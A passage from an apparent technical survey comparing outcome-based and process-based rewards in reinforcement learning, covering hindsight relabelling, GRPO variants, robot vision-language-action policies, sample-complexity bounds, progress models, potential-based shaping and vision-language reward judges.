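The method needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that a policy took while pursuing a different goal. It also assumes that the goals reached eventually lead to the intended one. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that random exploration still has to reach the task's real goals, and that the chance of reaching them falls exponentially with their distance.

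A position can serve as a goal directly, but a robot that follows spoken or written instructions needs a description of what it did. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, get this description from a vision-language model:

1. If a group's success rate is below 80%, the system picks one of its failed attempts at random.
2. The model watches the video and writes an instruction that the attempt fulfilled. It can also answer "Nothing" if the robot never touched anything.
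3. The model judges every attempt in the group against the new instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it is unsure.
4. GRPO trains the policy on the original group and the relabelled one.

In the third step the vision-language model acts as an outcome reward model, so its mistakes enter the training data.

On the simulated task "close the microwave", the policy started with no successes, and training with ordinary GRPO never produced one. With relabelling, the policy learned from attempts that had put a mug inside the microwave or pulled its door open, and it reached 60% success after 60 training steps. On a wider set of simulated tasks, ordinary GRPO could use only 20% to 40% of its groups, while relabelling made 70% to 80% usable and matched ordinary GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. On a real robot arm, relabelling raised success from 0%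 to 56% in 160 attempts, compared with 22% for ordinary GRPO.

Assigning random rewards to the unusable groups helped very little, so the improvement came from accurate descriptions, not just from having different rewards within a group. Xu and colleagues also tried imitating the relabelled attempts, which reached 1.5% success after 20 steps on one set of tasks, compared with 22.8% for ordinary GRPO and 29.1% for their own method. This fits the earlier proof by Eysenbach and colleagues that imitating relabelled successes can make a policy worse.

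Relabelling works only if the failed trajectories accomplish something recognisable and relevant. If a robot keeps closing its gripper on air, for example, the model has no accomplishment to describe.

### Getting a signal from an all-failed group

Some methods change the reward comparison so that an all-failed group still has an effect. Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, add an imaginary perfect attempt when they calculate the group's mean and standard deviation. If all eight real attempts fail, each gets an advantage of about −0.33 instead of zero. If one succeeds, its advantage falls from 2.47 to 1.76 and that of each failure changes from −0.35 to −0.50. (These figures use a slightly different standard deviation, so ordinary GRPO gives 2.47 here and not 2.65.)

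This makes everything the agent tried less likely, but doesn't show what to try instead. It helps only if the probability removed from the failures moves to something better, which is unlikely for the lock because ruling out one wrong combination leaves about a million others. Constant negative updates can also destabilise training, so Nan and colleagues limit them more tightly than positive ones.

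Their results were modest and came from math. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the model solved 10.9% on the first attempt, compared with 10.0% for ordinary GRPO. With 256 attempts, it solved 60.0%, compared with 53.3% for GRPO, a difference of two problems.

Prism-GRPO, the method of Deng and colleagues, instead ranks robot attempts that had the same outcome by how well the robot moved:

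R = success + λq

The quality score q lies between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.2, so the worst success still ranks above the best failure. In the main experiments, q was higher when the robot put less force on objects it was not supposed to touch. The method doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, because that would inflate small differences in quality to the same size as the difference between success and failure.

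On four simulated two-armed tasks, Prism-GRPO matched ordinary GRPO's best success rates with up to 56% fewer attempts. It assumes that careful movement and success are correlated. If no attempt succeeds, q is the only signal, and a robot that never moves will score very well on it. Deng and colleagues therefore require a starting policy that succeeds at least occasionally.

### What a pretrained policy changes

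Suppose a pretrained robot policy picks the right action at each step of the lock 90% of the time, instead of the 25% it would get by choosing at random. Its success rate over ten steps is then 35% instead of one in a million, and all eight attempts fail in only 3% of groups. Over 100 steps, however, it would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. Pretraining greatly reduces the number of attempts needed to find a success, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

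Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, trained a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. The policy first imitated demonstrations and then trained with GRPO on a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Before-and-after results on five simulated tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, show how much the start matters:

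| Demonstrations | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

Without demonstrations, the policy never succeeded, so it learned nothing. But the starting success rate doesn't determine the final one. On LIBERO-Long, a set of longer simulated tasks, a policy trained on one demonstration per task improved from 17.3% to 91.7%. RoboTwin 2.0 varies the clutter, lighting and table height, which may make its tasks harder to master.

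Li and colleagues also encouraged exploration. They discarded groups of trajectories that all had the same outcome, had the policy choose actions more randomly, and let the probability of unlikely actions rise faster. Each change added roughly 10 to 15 percentage points on LIBERO-Long. The policy also found methods that weren't in the demonstrations, such as pushing a can into place instead of picking it up. A reward for task completion alone allows this because it doesn't favour the demonstrated method.

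*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, November 2025) instead leaves the pretrained policy unchanged during reinforcement learning. For each task, a small second policy learns a limited correction to the pretrained policy's actions. Half of each training batch comes from the pretrained policy's successes, so the second policy trains on rewarded attempts from the start. The pretrained policy then learns from the corrected policy's successful attempts.

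The table lists success rates before and after training for both methods. The rates for Xiao and colleagues are for the pretrained policy after that final step.

| Method | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| Li and colleagues | LIBERO, all demonstrations | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| Li and colleagues | RoboTwin 2.0, 12 tasks | 38.3% | 68.8% |
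| Li and colleagues | Four real tasks, after training in simulation | 17.5% | 38.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | LIBERO, OpenVLA policy | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues | LIBERO, π0 policy | 93.4% | 97.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues | SimplerEnv, four simulated tasks | 71.8% | 96.6% |

Xiao and colleagues also trained on a real robot arm. Within two hours, the corrected policy reached 100% success at inserting a peg and picking up a cube. In the cube task, a policy fine-tuned on the resulting data succeeded in all 30 trials, while one fine-tuned on human demonstrations succeeded in 10. The human demonstrations never showed how to recover a cube stuck in a corner.

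With a capable starting policy, a plain success reward can work better than a more detailed one. *SimpleVLN* (2026) trained agents to follow directions through buildings. One reward was 1 for every success, and another gave successful attempts less for longer routes. The plain reward led to a higher success rate on both benchmarks, 70.1% against 68.9% and 71.0% against 67.7%.

Human help can narrow the problem further. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, April 2026) trained real robots on tasks that need millimetre precision. The pretrained policy handles the easy part. Just before the hard part, a person hands control to a small policy that refines the pretrained policy's actions. The person can take over to correct a mistake, and labels each attempt a success or a failure at the end. On the hard part of driving in a screw, success rose from 20% to 65%. The method needed between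 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data per task, but a person had to pay attention throughout training.

These robots could succeed, so credit assignment became the harder problem. Each robot sends 50 commands per second, and the hard part of each job lasts 250 to 1,000 commands. Two methods that chose one command at a time, including the one by Xiao and colleagues, failed to learn to plug in an Ethernet cable. RL Token chooses ten commands at once, so its value function has to carry the final reward back through only 25 to 100 decisions.

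*π*0.6* (2025) shows how one label per attempt can produce an estimate for every step. The robot loses 1 point for each step, plus a large fixed number of points if the attempt fails. A value function trained on these totals predicts how many steps remain until success. If the prediction jumps from 50 steps to 200 when a mug slips, the last few actions were probably a mistake, although nobody labelled them. The prediction is only reliable in situations where earlier attempts have both succeeded and failed, so it can't replace exploration.

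## Whether outcome labels require more data than step labels

Opening the combination lock took about a million attempts with a reward only at the end, and 40 with a signal after each step. A common argument extends this gap to every long task:

1. A step-labelled attempt gives the learner H numbers, while an outcome-labelled attempt gives it one.
2. With K actions at each of H steps, there are K^H possible sequences of actions.
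3. The outcome of one sequence gives no information about the others.
4. Learning from outcomes therefore takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with H.

The counts of labels and sequences are correct, but different attempts often share steps, so the outcome of one sequence can help predict the outcome of another. How much it helps depends on how the steps combine into the outcome and which steps the data contain.

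### What overlapping attempts reveal

Suppose the mug robot earns some points for its grasp and some for its route to the sink, but receives only the total score. It has tried three of the four combinations of grasp and route.

| Grasp | Route | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Handle | Over the rack | 0.9 |
| Handle | Past the tap | 0.6 |
| Rim | Over the rack | 0.5 |
| Rim | Past the tap | Not tried |

Going past the tap instead of over the rack lowers the total by 0.3 points, and grasping the rim instead of the handle lowers it by 0.4. The untried combination of the two should therefore earn 0.2. The totals don't determine the separate rewards, since the handle could earn 0.6 and the rack route 0.3, or the handle 0.5 and the rack route 0.4. This doesn't matter for choosing a policy, because both splits give the same total for every attempt.

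The prediction assumes that a route is worth the same after either grasp. If a mug held by the rim tends to slip near the tap, the two grasps lead to different states, and the robot has to try the fourth combination to learn its reward.

With one state per step and exact totals, H(K − 1) + 1 well-chosen attempts are enough to predict all K^H totals. If each attempt at the ten-step lock with four choices per step returned the number of right choices, 31 attempts would be enough.

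### Fitting step rewards to totals

Jia and colleagues turn this idea into a general method for learning from a fixed dataset:

1. Split the outcome-labelled trajectories into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the step rewards whose sums best match the outcomes:

   r̂ = argmin Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

3. Use r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
4. Train on the second half with any algorithm that expects step rewards.

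The method works if r̂ correctly predicts the average reward of policies that did not collect the data. Let J(π) be the true average reward of policy π and J_r̂(π) the average that the fitted rewards predict. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the true step rewards are among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √(C_sa · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of trajectories, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and ≲ leaves out a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories. The bound is polynomial in the horizon H, so the number of trajectories grows exponentially with H only if C_sa does.

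C_sa measures how well the data cover the states and actions that π uses. It compares how often π reaches a state and takes an action there with how often the data contain the same pair, and takes the largest ratio:

C_sa = max d^π(s, a) / d^data(s, a)

The intuitive argument implicitly uses a different ratio, which compares whole trajectories:

C_traj = max d^π(τ) / d^data(τ)

Suppose the data come from a robot that chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, with one state per step. A policy that always takes the same sequence of 20 actions has C_sa = 2, because each of its actions appears in half of the attempts at that step. Its C_traj is 2²⁰, or about a million, because only about one attempt in a million contains all 20 actions.

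The smaller ratio is enough, which is surprising because the fitted rewards could be too high early in an attempt and too low later. Those errors would cancel in the data but could add up under a new policy. Jia and colleagues prove that this can't happen on a large scale in states that appear often in the data. Many attempts pass through such a state, and what happens after it doesn't depend on how the attempt got there, so attempts with different beginnings have the same range of endings. If the error in the beginnings varied widely, some totals would be clearly wrong and the fit would be poor. States where the error does vary widely must therefore be rare in the data, and C_sa limits how much more often the new policy can visit them.

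This basic version needs data that cover every policy the training algorithm might produce. A more cautious version, which gives low estimates where data are scarce, needs coverage only of the best policy. Step labels can't replace coverage either. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) shows that, in a model where rewards depend on features of states and actions, no choice of reward labels can make up for data that leave out a feature the best policy relies on.

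The advantage of C_sa disappears when the state contains the whole history. Jia and colleagues give the example of a language model whose state is all the text so far. The last state then contains the entire trajectory, so the two ratios are essentially the same. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that, for this kind of problem, an algorithm that can only sample complete sequences and check their rewards needs a number of checks at least proportional to the coverage of whole sequences. The advantage can remain for a robot or web agent if the same scene or page recurs and shows everything that matters for what follows.

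### The price of a single label

Even with good coverage, outcome labels can cost more. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found matching upper and lower bounds for fixed datasets in June 2026. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so the total can be as high as H. Coming within ε of the best policy's total takes on the order of

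H⁴ · C_sa / ε²

outcome-labelled trajectories, apart from logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds for constant C_sa. With step labels, the known lower bound is H³/ε². In the worst case, the price of having one label is therefore about one extra factor of H, or 50 times as many trajectories for a 50-step task.

The lower bound comes from a chain of H steps with two actions at each. One action earns an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other earns (1 − Δ)/2. The outcome label is randomly H or 0, with probabilities that make its average equal to the total reward. Correcting one action changes the chance of the high label by only Δ/H, which is hard to detect because the labels are random. If each step had its own random label of 1 or 0, the same correction would change the chance of a 1 at that step by Δ.

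A signal H times weaker takes H² times as many attempts to detect, so the gap on this chain is larger than a factor of H. The gap between the worst cases is smaller because the worst case for step labels is harder than this chain. Noise also accounts for much of the data needed, since H + 1 suitable attempts would be enough if the label gave the exact total.

Ren and Xie extend their bound to preferences between two attempts, with the same powers of H in the main term. But the extended bound also contains constants that depend on how preferences relate to rewards, and these can grow exponentially with the range of possible total rewards.

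### When the steps do not add up

Many tasks succeed only if every step does. The outcome is then a product of step results, not a sum:

R = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_H, where each r is 0 or 1

Ren and Xie prove that this can make outcome learning exponentially hard even when C_sa is 2. In their example, the data come from random attempts at a lock with two choices per step. With up to 2^(H−2) attempts (262,144 for 20 steps), any method can still produce a policy whose success rate is at least 12.5 percentage points below the best. A single step-labelled attempt would reveal the whole combination, because if a choice is labelled wrong, the other must be right.

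The outcomes of failed attempts no longer help predict one another, because changing one choice in the lock changes the outcome only if all the others are already right. In the mug table, by contrast, changing the grasp changed the total whichever route the robot took.

Ren and Xie measure this loss of information with a coefficient κ, the largest possible ratio of the mean squared difference between two sets of step rewards to the mean squared difference between the outcomes they produce, with both means taken over the data. In the lock, κ is at least H · 2^(H−1), or 5,120 for ten steps. A second coefficient, χ, measures how much later steps obscure the value of earlier ones during planning. If an attempt will almost certainly fail later, getting the current step right barely changes its chance of success.

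Ren and Xie prove a bound that grows only as a power of H when both coefficients are moderate and the outcome can be computed backwards from the last step, by combining each step's reward with the result of the later steps. The combination must be linear in the later result, must not amplify it, and must change smoothly with the step reward. A game that ends at the first non-positive reward violates the smoothness condition. Rewards of 1, 1 and −1 total 1, as do ten rewards of 0.1, so a serious mistake cannot be seen from the outcome. The conditions for the bound are sufficient, but they do not claim that every learnable task meets them.

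The exponential result also depends on the data being random. The pretrained policy described earlier opens a ten-step lock in about a third of its attempts, and a single success reveals the combination.

In Ren and Xie's lock, the state shows only the step number. Suppose instead that the lock clicks differently after a mistake, so that the state also shows whether all choices so far were right. Success is then a reward for reaching the right final state, and the theory for sums applies. Learning from random data is still hard, but now because of coverage rather than labels, since almost no attempts reach that state and C_sa grows exponentially. An agent that chooses its own attempts, however, can use the clicks.

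### Agents that collect their own data

Such an agent has no fixed dataset whose coverage one could measure. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) instead uses coverability (C_cov), the coverage that the best possible dataset would give for all the policies under consideration. The ten-step lock with clicks has two states and four actions at each step, so its C_cov is at most 8, and the same bound would hold for a longer lock.

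They prove that an agent can come within ε of the best policy using on the order of

C_cov · H³ / ε²

episodes, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the candidate functions. This is within about one factor of H of a standard method that sees every step reward. (Here the total reward is at most 1, so the powers of H are not comparable with those of Ren and Xie.) In the lock with clicks, an agent that deliberately tries to reach new states needs only about 40 attempts, although no reward arrives until the end.

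These bounds don't automatically apply to commonly used methods. Chen and colleagues' algorithm explores by optimism and solves a computationally inefficient optimization problem in each round, although there is a simpler version for deterministic environments. Methods that search only among policies, without learning values, can't always benefit from low coverability, even when the learner can return to states it has visited. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this using combination locks with complex observations. GRPO learns no value function, so the favourable bound gives it no guarantee.

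The order of fitting and exploring matters too. Fitting the reward first can trap an agent, as Chen and colleagues show with a two-step problem. The first action makes no difference, and the second is a choice between A and B. Two reward functions are possible:

| Reward function | First step | Second step, A | Second step, B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
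| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

An agent that has only tried B can't tell the two functions apart, because both predict a total of 0.39 for B. If it chooses the false one, B looks better than A, so it keeps choosing B and never collects the evidence that would correct the error. The loss is only 0.01, but more episodes never reduce it. Chen and colleagues avoid this by choosing the rewards and values together, favouring combinations that fit the data and predict a high total. The true function predicts 0.40 for A, so the agent tries A. Jia and colleagues can safely fit rewards first because they assume that the dataset already covers both actions.

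### Two steps that hide each other

A different problem with two steps gives an exponential gap between the kinds of labels. The agent first picks a direction a from a large set of directions in d dimensions, and the target is a hidden direction v. Let x be the cosine of the angle between them, so x = 1 when the agent has found the target. In the second step, the agent's new action makes no difference. The average rewards are:

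- First step: [max(x − b, 0) + x + 1] / 3
- Second step: (1 − x) / 3
- Total: 2/3 + max(x − b, 0) / 3

The threshold b is high enough that only the target exceeds it. The second reward shows how close the agent's guess was, so an agent that sees it can work out the target with on the order of d²/ε² episodes. In the total, the two terms with x cancel, so every wrong direction earns 2/3 on average, however close it is to the target. An agent that sees only the total therefore has to find the target by trial and error.

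With b = 2/3, the target earns 7/9. The number of directions can grow like 1.5^(d/2), which is more than 600 million for d = 100. Outcome learning therefore needs a number of episodes exponential in d, even though the task has only two steps. This is consistent with the positive result because C_cov is also exponential here. Each direction leads to its own state, so no dataset can cover them all well. Step labels avoid the problem because a simple formula connects the rewards in all those states.

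### What step labels add in real tasks

All these comparisons assume that the steps have rewards of their own. In many real tasks they don't. If success depends only on the final state, as in the simplest definition of task completion, then

r₁ = r₂ = … = r_(H−1) = 0 and r_H = R

The true step rewards would be zeros followed by the verdict, so they would contain the same information as the outcome label. The rewards couldn't cancel as they do in the two-step problem, and there could be no confusion about how to divide the total among the steps.

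A practical process reward model therefore supplies something else. Suppose the mug robot has just grasped the handle securely:

| Label for the grasp | Value | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| True step reward | 0 | The definition of success |
| Validity | Correct | A person or model that knows how to do the task |
| Progress estimate | Chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | Earlier attempts, new attempts from this point, or a model's general knowledge |

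A progress estimate fitted to outcomes that the learner already has adds no new information, though it may make those outcomes easier to learn from. New attempts from each step do add information, but someone has to pay for them. Finishing the task eight times from each of 100 steps would take 800 attempts to label one trajectory. A person or a pretrained model brings knowledge from outside the dataset. (The next section takes up advantages, which are one way to turn progress into step rewards.)

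Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates when validity labels become necessary. The learner sees all the states and the final result, but not whether each step was correct. Every later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step by a factor η, which is less than 1. With n attempts and an initial signal of strength Δ², the learner can evaluate only steps within about

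log(nΔ²) / log(1/η)

steps of the end. In an example from chip manufacturing with 10,000 test wafers and Δ² = 0.2, this limit is 47 steps for η = 0.85 and 72 steps for η = 0.90. A 50-stage process would need an inspection along the way in the first case but not in the second. At η = 0.85, each additional step takes about 18% more wafers. Emadi notes that the result of Jia and colleagues doesn't apply here, because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with H.

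If a good and a bad early step lead to nearly the same final results, the choice between them matters little to the current policy's success rate, though it may matter to a better policy. A robot that usually drops the mug on the way to the sink gains little from a good grasp, but the grasp will become important once the robot stops dropping things. Until then, training with a validity label that marks the grasp as correct can help the robot keep using it.

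Such labels can also be wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that process reward models are learned estimates, so they can be biased or poorly calibrated, and a policy can exploit their errors. The theorems for step labels assume that the labels are correct on average, and more data doesn't correct a wrong estimate of progress.

In practice, process rewards can still help a great deal. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), agents trained to analyse data were more accurate when they received process rewards as well as outcome rewards. With outcome rewards alone, the agent's choices became much less varied, its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps, and the share of problems it solved at least once in three attempts did not grow. When process rewards were added, its choices stayed more varied and its reward kept rising.

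This fits Jia and colleagues' suggestion that such gaps come from the training algorithm, not from a lack of information in outcome labels. But the experiment can't settle this, because the process reward model may also have supplied knowledge missing from the outcomes.

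## Outcome and process rewards compared in embodied tasks

Step rewards can help by adding knowledge or by making outcomes easier to learn from. Robot experiments are a good way to distinguish these two effects, because some step rewards for robots draw on thousands of hours of other people's videos, while others use only the successes and failures of the robot's own attempts.

### Progress between two frames

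A successful demonstration provides progress labels for free, if one assumes that a later frame is always closer to completion. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, build a process reward model called VLAC on this assumption. It takes two images and a task description and predicts how much closer to completion the second image is. For frames i and i + Δt of a demonstration with T frames, the label is

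c = Δt / (T − i)

The label is the share of the remaining work that the robot did between the two frames. Going from frame 20 to frame 60 of 100 covers 40 of the remaining 80 frames, so the label is 0.5. Reversing the pair gives a negative label. Pairs of nearly identical frames get a label of 0, as do the roughly 5% of pairs that are deliberately given the wrong task description.

VLAC also learns to recognise completion. Zhai and colleagues label frames in the first 80% of a demonstration "not done" and those in the last 5% "done". They leave out the frames in between because the exact moment of completion is uncertain. The training data include more than 3,000 hours of human video and 1,200 hours of robot data. With VLAC as the reward, the success rate on four real-world tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes.

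Taken literally, the formula treats backward steps unevenly. Going back from frame 90 to frame 40 would give −50/10, or −5. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, scale the two directions separately. Let Φ(s) be the progress in state s, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. The label for a move from state p to state q is

- forward: [Φ(q) − Φ(p)] / [1 − Φ(p)]
- backward: [Φ(q) − Φ(p)] / Φ(p)

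A move from 0.5 to 0.75 progress is labeled 0.5, and a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 is labeled −0.5. The labels stay between −1 and 1, and the estimated progress always stays between 0 and 1 when a chain of predictions is added up.

Robo-Dopamine also bases progress on sub-tasks, not on elapsed time alone. People mark the key moments in each demonstration, and every sub-task between them gets an equal share of the progress, so a brief insertion counts as much as a long carry. To limit drift, the system averages three estimates, which start from the previous frame, the first frame and a picture of the goal. On three real tasks, policies trained with the average succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% to 70.0% for policies trained with a single estimate.

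### Advantages from outcomes

A value function fitted to outcomes can also score steps, without any outside knowledge. If the only reward comes at the end, the score for a step is

V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where V is the current policy's chance of success. Averaged over what might happen next, this score equals the advantage of the action. For the knocked-out mug, the scores might look like this:

| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | Score |
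|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the mug securely | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Set it down in the sink | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Catch the handle while withdrawing | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

The scores add up to −0.5, which is the outcome (0) minus the chance of success at the start (0.5). They divide the single result among the steps, and most of the blame falls on the withdrawal.

The scores depend on what the current policy can do, so a good grasp earns nothing if the robot always drops the mug later. A progress model trained on demonstrations would still reward the grasp, because grasps lead to success in the demonstrations.

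### Matching the states visited in successes

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, published in June 2026, get step rewards from outcomes by comparing where successful and failed attempts went. Their reward is

r(s, a) = r_out(s) + λ · clip( log [w₊(s, a) / w₋(s, a)] )

r_out is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. At each step of an attempt, w₊ is the share of successful attempts in which the robot took action a in state s, and w₋ is the same share for failed attempts. The clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ sets the weight of the clipped term.

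Suppose the mug robot has 20 successes and 80 failures. A secure grasp by the handle appears in 18 of the successes (90%) and 16 of the failures (20%), so its term is log 4.5, or about 1.5. An empty grasp appears in no successes, so it gets the minimum, −β.

Counting works only if the same states recur exactly, and camera images never do, so Tsao and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones. If the classifier's output is f, then f/(1 − f) estimates the ratio. They keep training the classifier as new attempts come in.

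Tsao and colleagues prove that, with counts and a deterministic environment, any policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes the success rate. This holds for any positive λ and β and for past attempts from any source. A failed attempt must at some point leave the path of every recorded success, and each step after that earns the minimum. Staying on the path of a recorded success would have earned at least the minimum at each step, plus 1 for completing the task. So failing is never the best choice when success is possible.

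This argument fails in a random environment, because repeating a successful attempt's actions may not repeat its result. The experiments also depart from the theorem by using one classifier for all steps of an attempt instead of a separate one for each. A robot could then earn a positive reward repeatedly by waiting in a state typical of successes. Regularly updating the classifier should limit this, since attempts that wait and then fail become failure examples, which lower that state's score.

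The main experiments fine-tuned pretrained policies either by learning a small correction to the policy's actions or with DSRL, which leaves the policy unchanged and learns to choose the random noise from which it generates each action. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the visitation reward led to final success rates above 80% with both methods. With the learned corrections, it either reached the final level in at most half the steps or reached a higher level. On three tasks from RoboCasa, another kitchen simulator, the visitation reward raised success to about 90%, while neither the outcome reward alone nor the other reward designs tested improved it. On a real arm, success with the visitation reward passed 80% on three tasks, and the outcome reward alone produced no learning on two of them.

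Both sides of this comparison had the same outcome labels, so the step rewards added no information. The gain must come from how the learning algorithm uses the outcomes, which supports the suggestion by Jia and colleagues in the previous section.

The visitation reward worked better than two other uses of the same outcomes, which were adding a term that imitates the successful attempts and keeping a fixed set of early successes. Learning slowed down when Tsao and colleagues mixed successes into the set of failures, so the failures mattered too. On two simple tasks with 200 demonstrations, however, the method only matched GAIL, an older method that compares the robot's behaviour with demonstrations and ignores outcomes.

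### Why raw progress pays a robot to linger

A simple way to use a progress model is to reward each step by the change in progress, Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t). Most reinforcement learning algorithms also discount, which means that a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much, with γ slightly below 1. Each state's progress then enters the total twice, first as a gain with weight γᵗ⁻¹ and one step later as a loss with weight γᵗ. The two don't quite cancel, and the total is

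−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The weights on the later states add up to 1, so the robot maximizes a weighted average of its future progress. Waiting at 0.9 progress is therefore nearly as good as finishing. A safe last step that finishes the task immediately is still worth taking, but one that is risky or requires a detour may not be.

Potential-based shaping, an established method that Tan and colleagues apply to their progress model, changes one factor and keeps the outcome reward:

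r = r_out + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

Now each state's progress is added once and subtracted once, both times with weight γᵗ, so it cancels. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and it doesn't depend on what the robot does, so the best policy is the same as under the outcome reward alone.

To put numbers on this, suppose the robot holds the mug above the sink with progress 0.9 and γ = 0.99. It has an awkward grip and can do one of three things:

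- keep holding the mug forever
- put the mug down and grasp it again, which lowers progress to 0.4 for 50 steps and then always succeeds
- let go now, which lands the mug in the sink 30% of the time and otherwise breaks it, leaving progress at 0

| Choice | Outcome only | Raw progress only | Outcome + raw progress | Outcome + shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep holding | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Grasp again | 0.61 | −0.14 | 0.47 | −0.29 |
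| Let go now | 0.30 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.60 |

With raw progress alone, holding the mug forever scores highest. Discounting makes grasping again look bad, because the loss of 0.5 comes immediately and the gain of 0.6 comes 50 steps later. Adding the outcome reward fixes that choice, but holding the mug still scores higher than letting go, although letting go sometimes succeeds and holding never does. With shaping, every entry is 0.9 below its value for the outcome reward alone, so the options are ranked correctly.

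The cancellation assumes that the attempt never ends. If it stops after T steps, a term γᵀΦ(s_T) is left over. A robot still holding the mug at step 100 would receive 0.366 × 0.9, or about 0.33, from this term. Setting Φ to zero at the end of every attempt removes it.

When Tan and colleagues replaced shaping in their full system, success on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. The robots learned to reach a state that was good enough and stay there.

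Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged only under the outcome reward it starts from. In Robo-Dopamine, that reward also comes from the progress model, because an attempt counts as complete when estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the model wrongly gives 0.96 to a mug on the rim of the sink, the attempt counts as complete, and shaping does not correct the error.

Tan and colleagues also compared their full system, which uses step rewards, with training on outcome rewards alone. On ten simulated tasks, the final success rates were almost the same, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but the full system needed 395 attempts to get most of the way to these rates, while outcome-only training needed 560. On eight real-world tasks, the difference in success rates was much larger, at 95.2% against 68.0%. However, the outcome-only result came from a different learning method, so the reward may explain only part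 of the difference.

### Learned verdicts and learned scores

Lee and colleagues chose the five-level scale for RoboReward after an experiment on three simulated tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, on three kinds of labels from the simulator: success or failure, progress from 0 to 1, and progress in five levels. Each model received the whole episode and gave one reward at the end, which DSRL used to improve a policy pretrained on demonstrations.

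Both kinds of progress score worked almost as well as the simulator's success signal, but the learned success verdict did much worse. The simulator's signal was also a yes or no, so the poor result came from the learned judge rather than the yes-or-no format.

One possible reason is that graded labels carry more information per training video. Another is that a graded judge can make smaller mistakes. Scoring a near-miss 5 instead of 4 is an error of a quarter of the scale, while a binary judge that calls it a success is off by the whole scale. More accurate versions of the graded judge also tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on new episodes and the resulting policy's performance.

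This experiment compares two formats for a final reward. It does not compare outcome rewards with process rewards, because every reward came once per episode.

VLMeg, a method from Liu and colleagues that sends one well-chosen frame to GPT-5.5, seems to support the opposite conclusion. They argue that vision-language models are better at recognising success than at estimating progress. When they trained policies from scratch on 12 simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, VLMeg did better on all 12 than RoboReward, Robometer, VLAC and Robo-Dopamine. The gap was largest on tasks that required precise contact. On easier tasks, such as closing a door, several of the other models also led to fairly high success rates. Robo-Dopamine still did much worse than VLMeg after it was fine-tuned on the same three to five expert videos that VLMeg used.

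However, VLMeg doesn't rely on the verdict alone. Its reward at every step is

r_t = exploration reward + 10 × verdict

The exploration reward is dense. The system compares each camera image with the generated video of the task and gives a higher reward when the robot follows the video. The verdict comes once, after the episode, and the system then adds it to every step.

Liu and colleagues removed the parts one at a time on four tasks, and later on six:

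- Without the verdict, the robot could earn a high reward by copying the arm movements in the video without moving the object.
- Without the exploration reward, the labels were reliable, but successes were too rare for efficient learning.
- When GPT-5.5 judged the last frame instead of the best-matching one, it made more mistakes and the policy learned less.

When the verdict had a weight of 1, the exploration reward dominated and the robot learned little about opening a faucet, while a weight of 50 made learning unstable on a plate-sliding task. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a much smaller open model, also led to far worse policies.

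The two studies differ in nearly everything that affects the result:

| | Robomimic test | VLMeg |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Pretrained on demonstrations | None |
| Judge | Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned on simulator labels | GPT-5.5, not fine-tuned |
| What the judge sees | The whole episode | One chosen frame, the first frame and a picture of success |
| Other reward | None | Dense exploration reward |
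| Best learned reward | Progress score per episode | Success verdict plus exploration reward |

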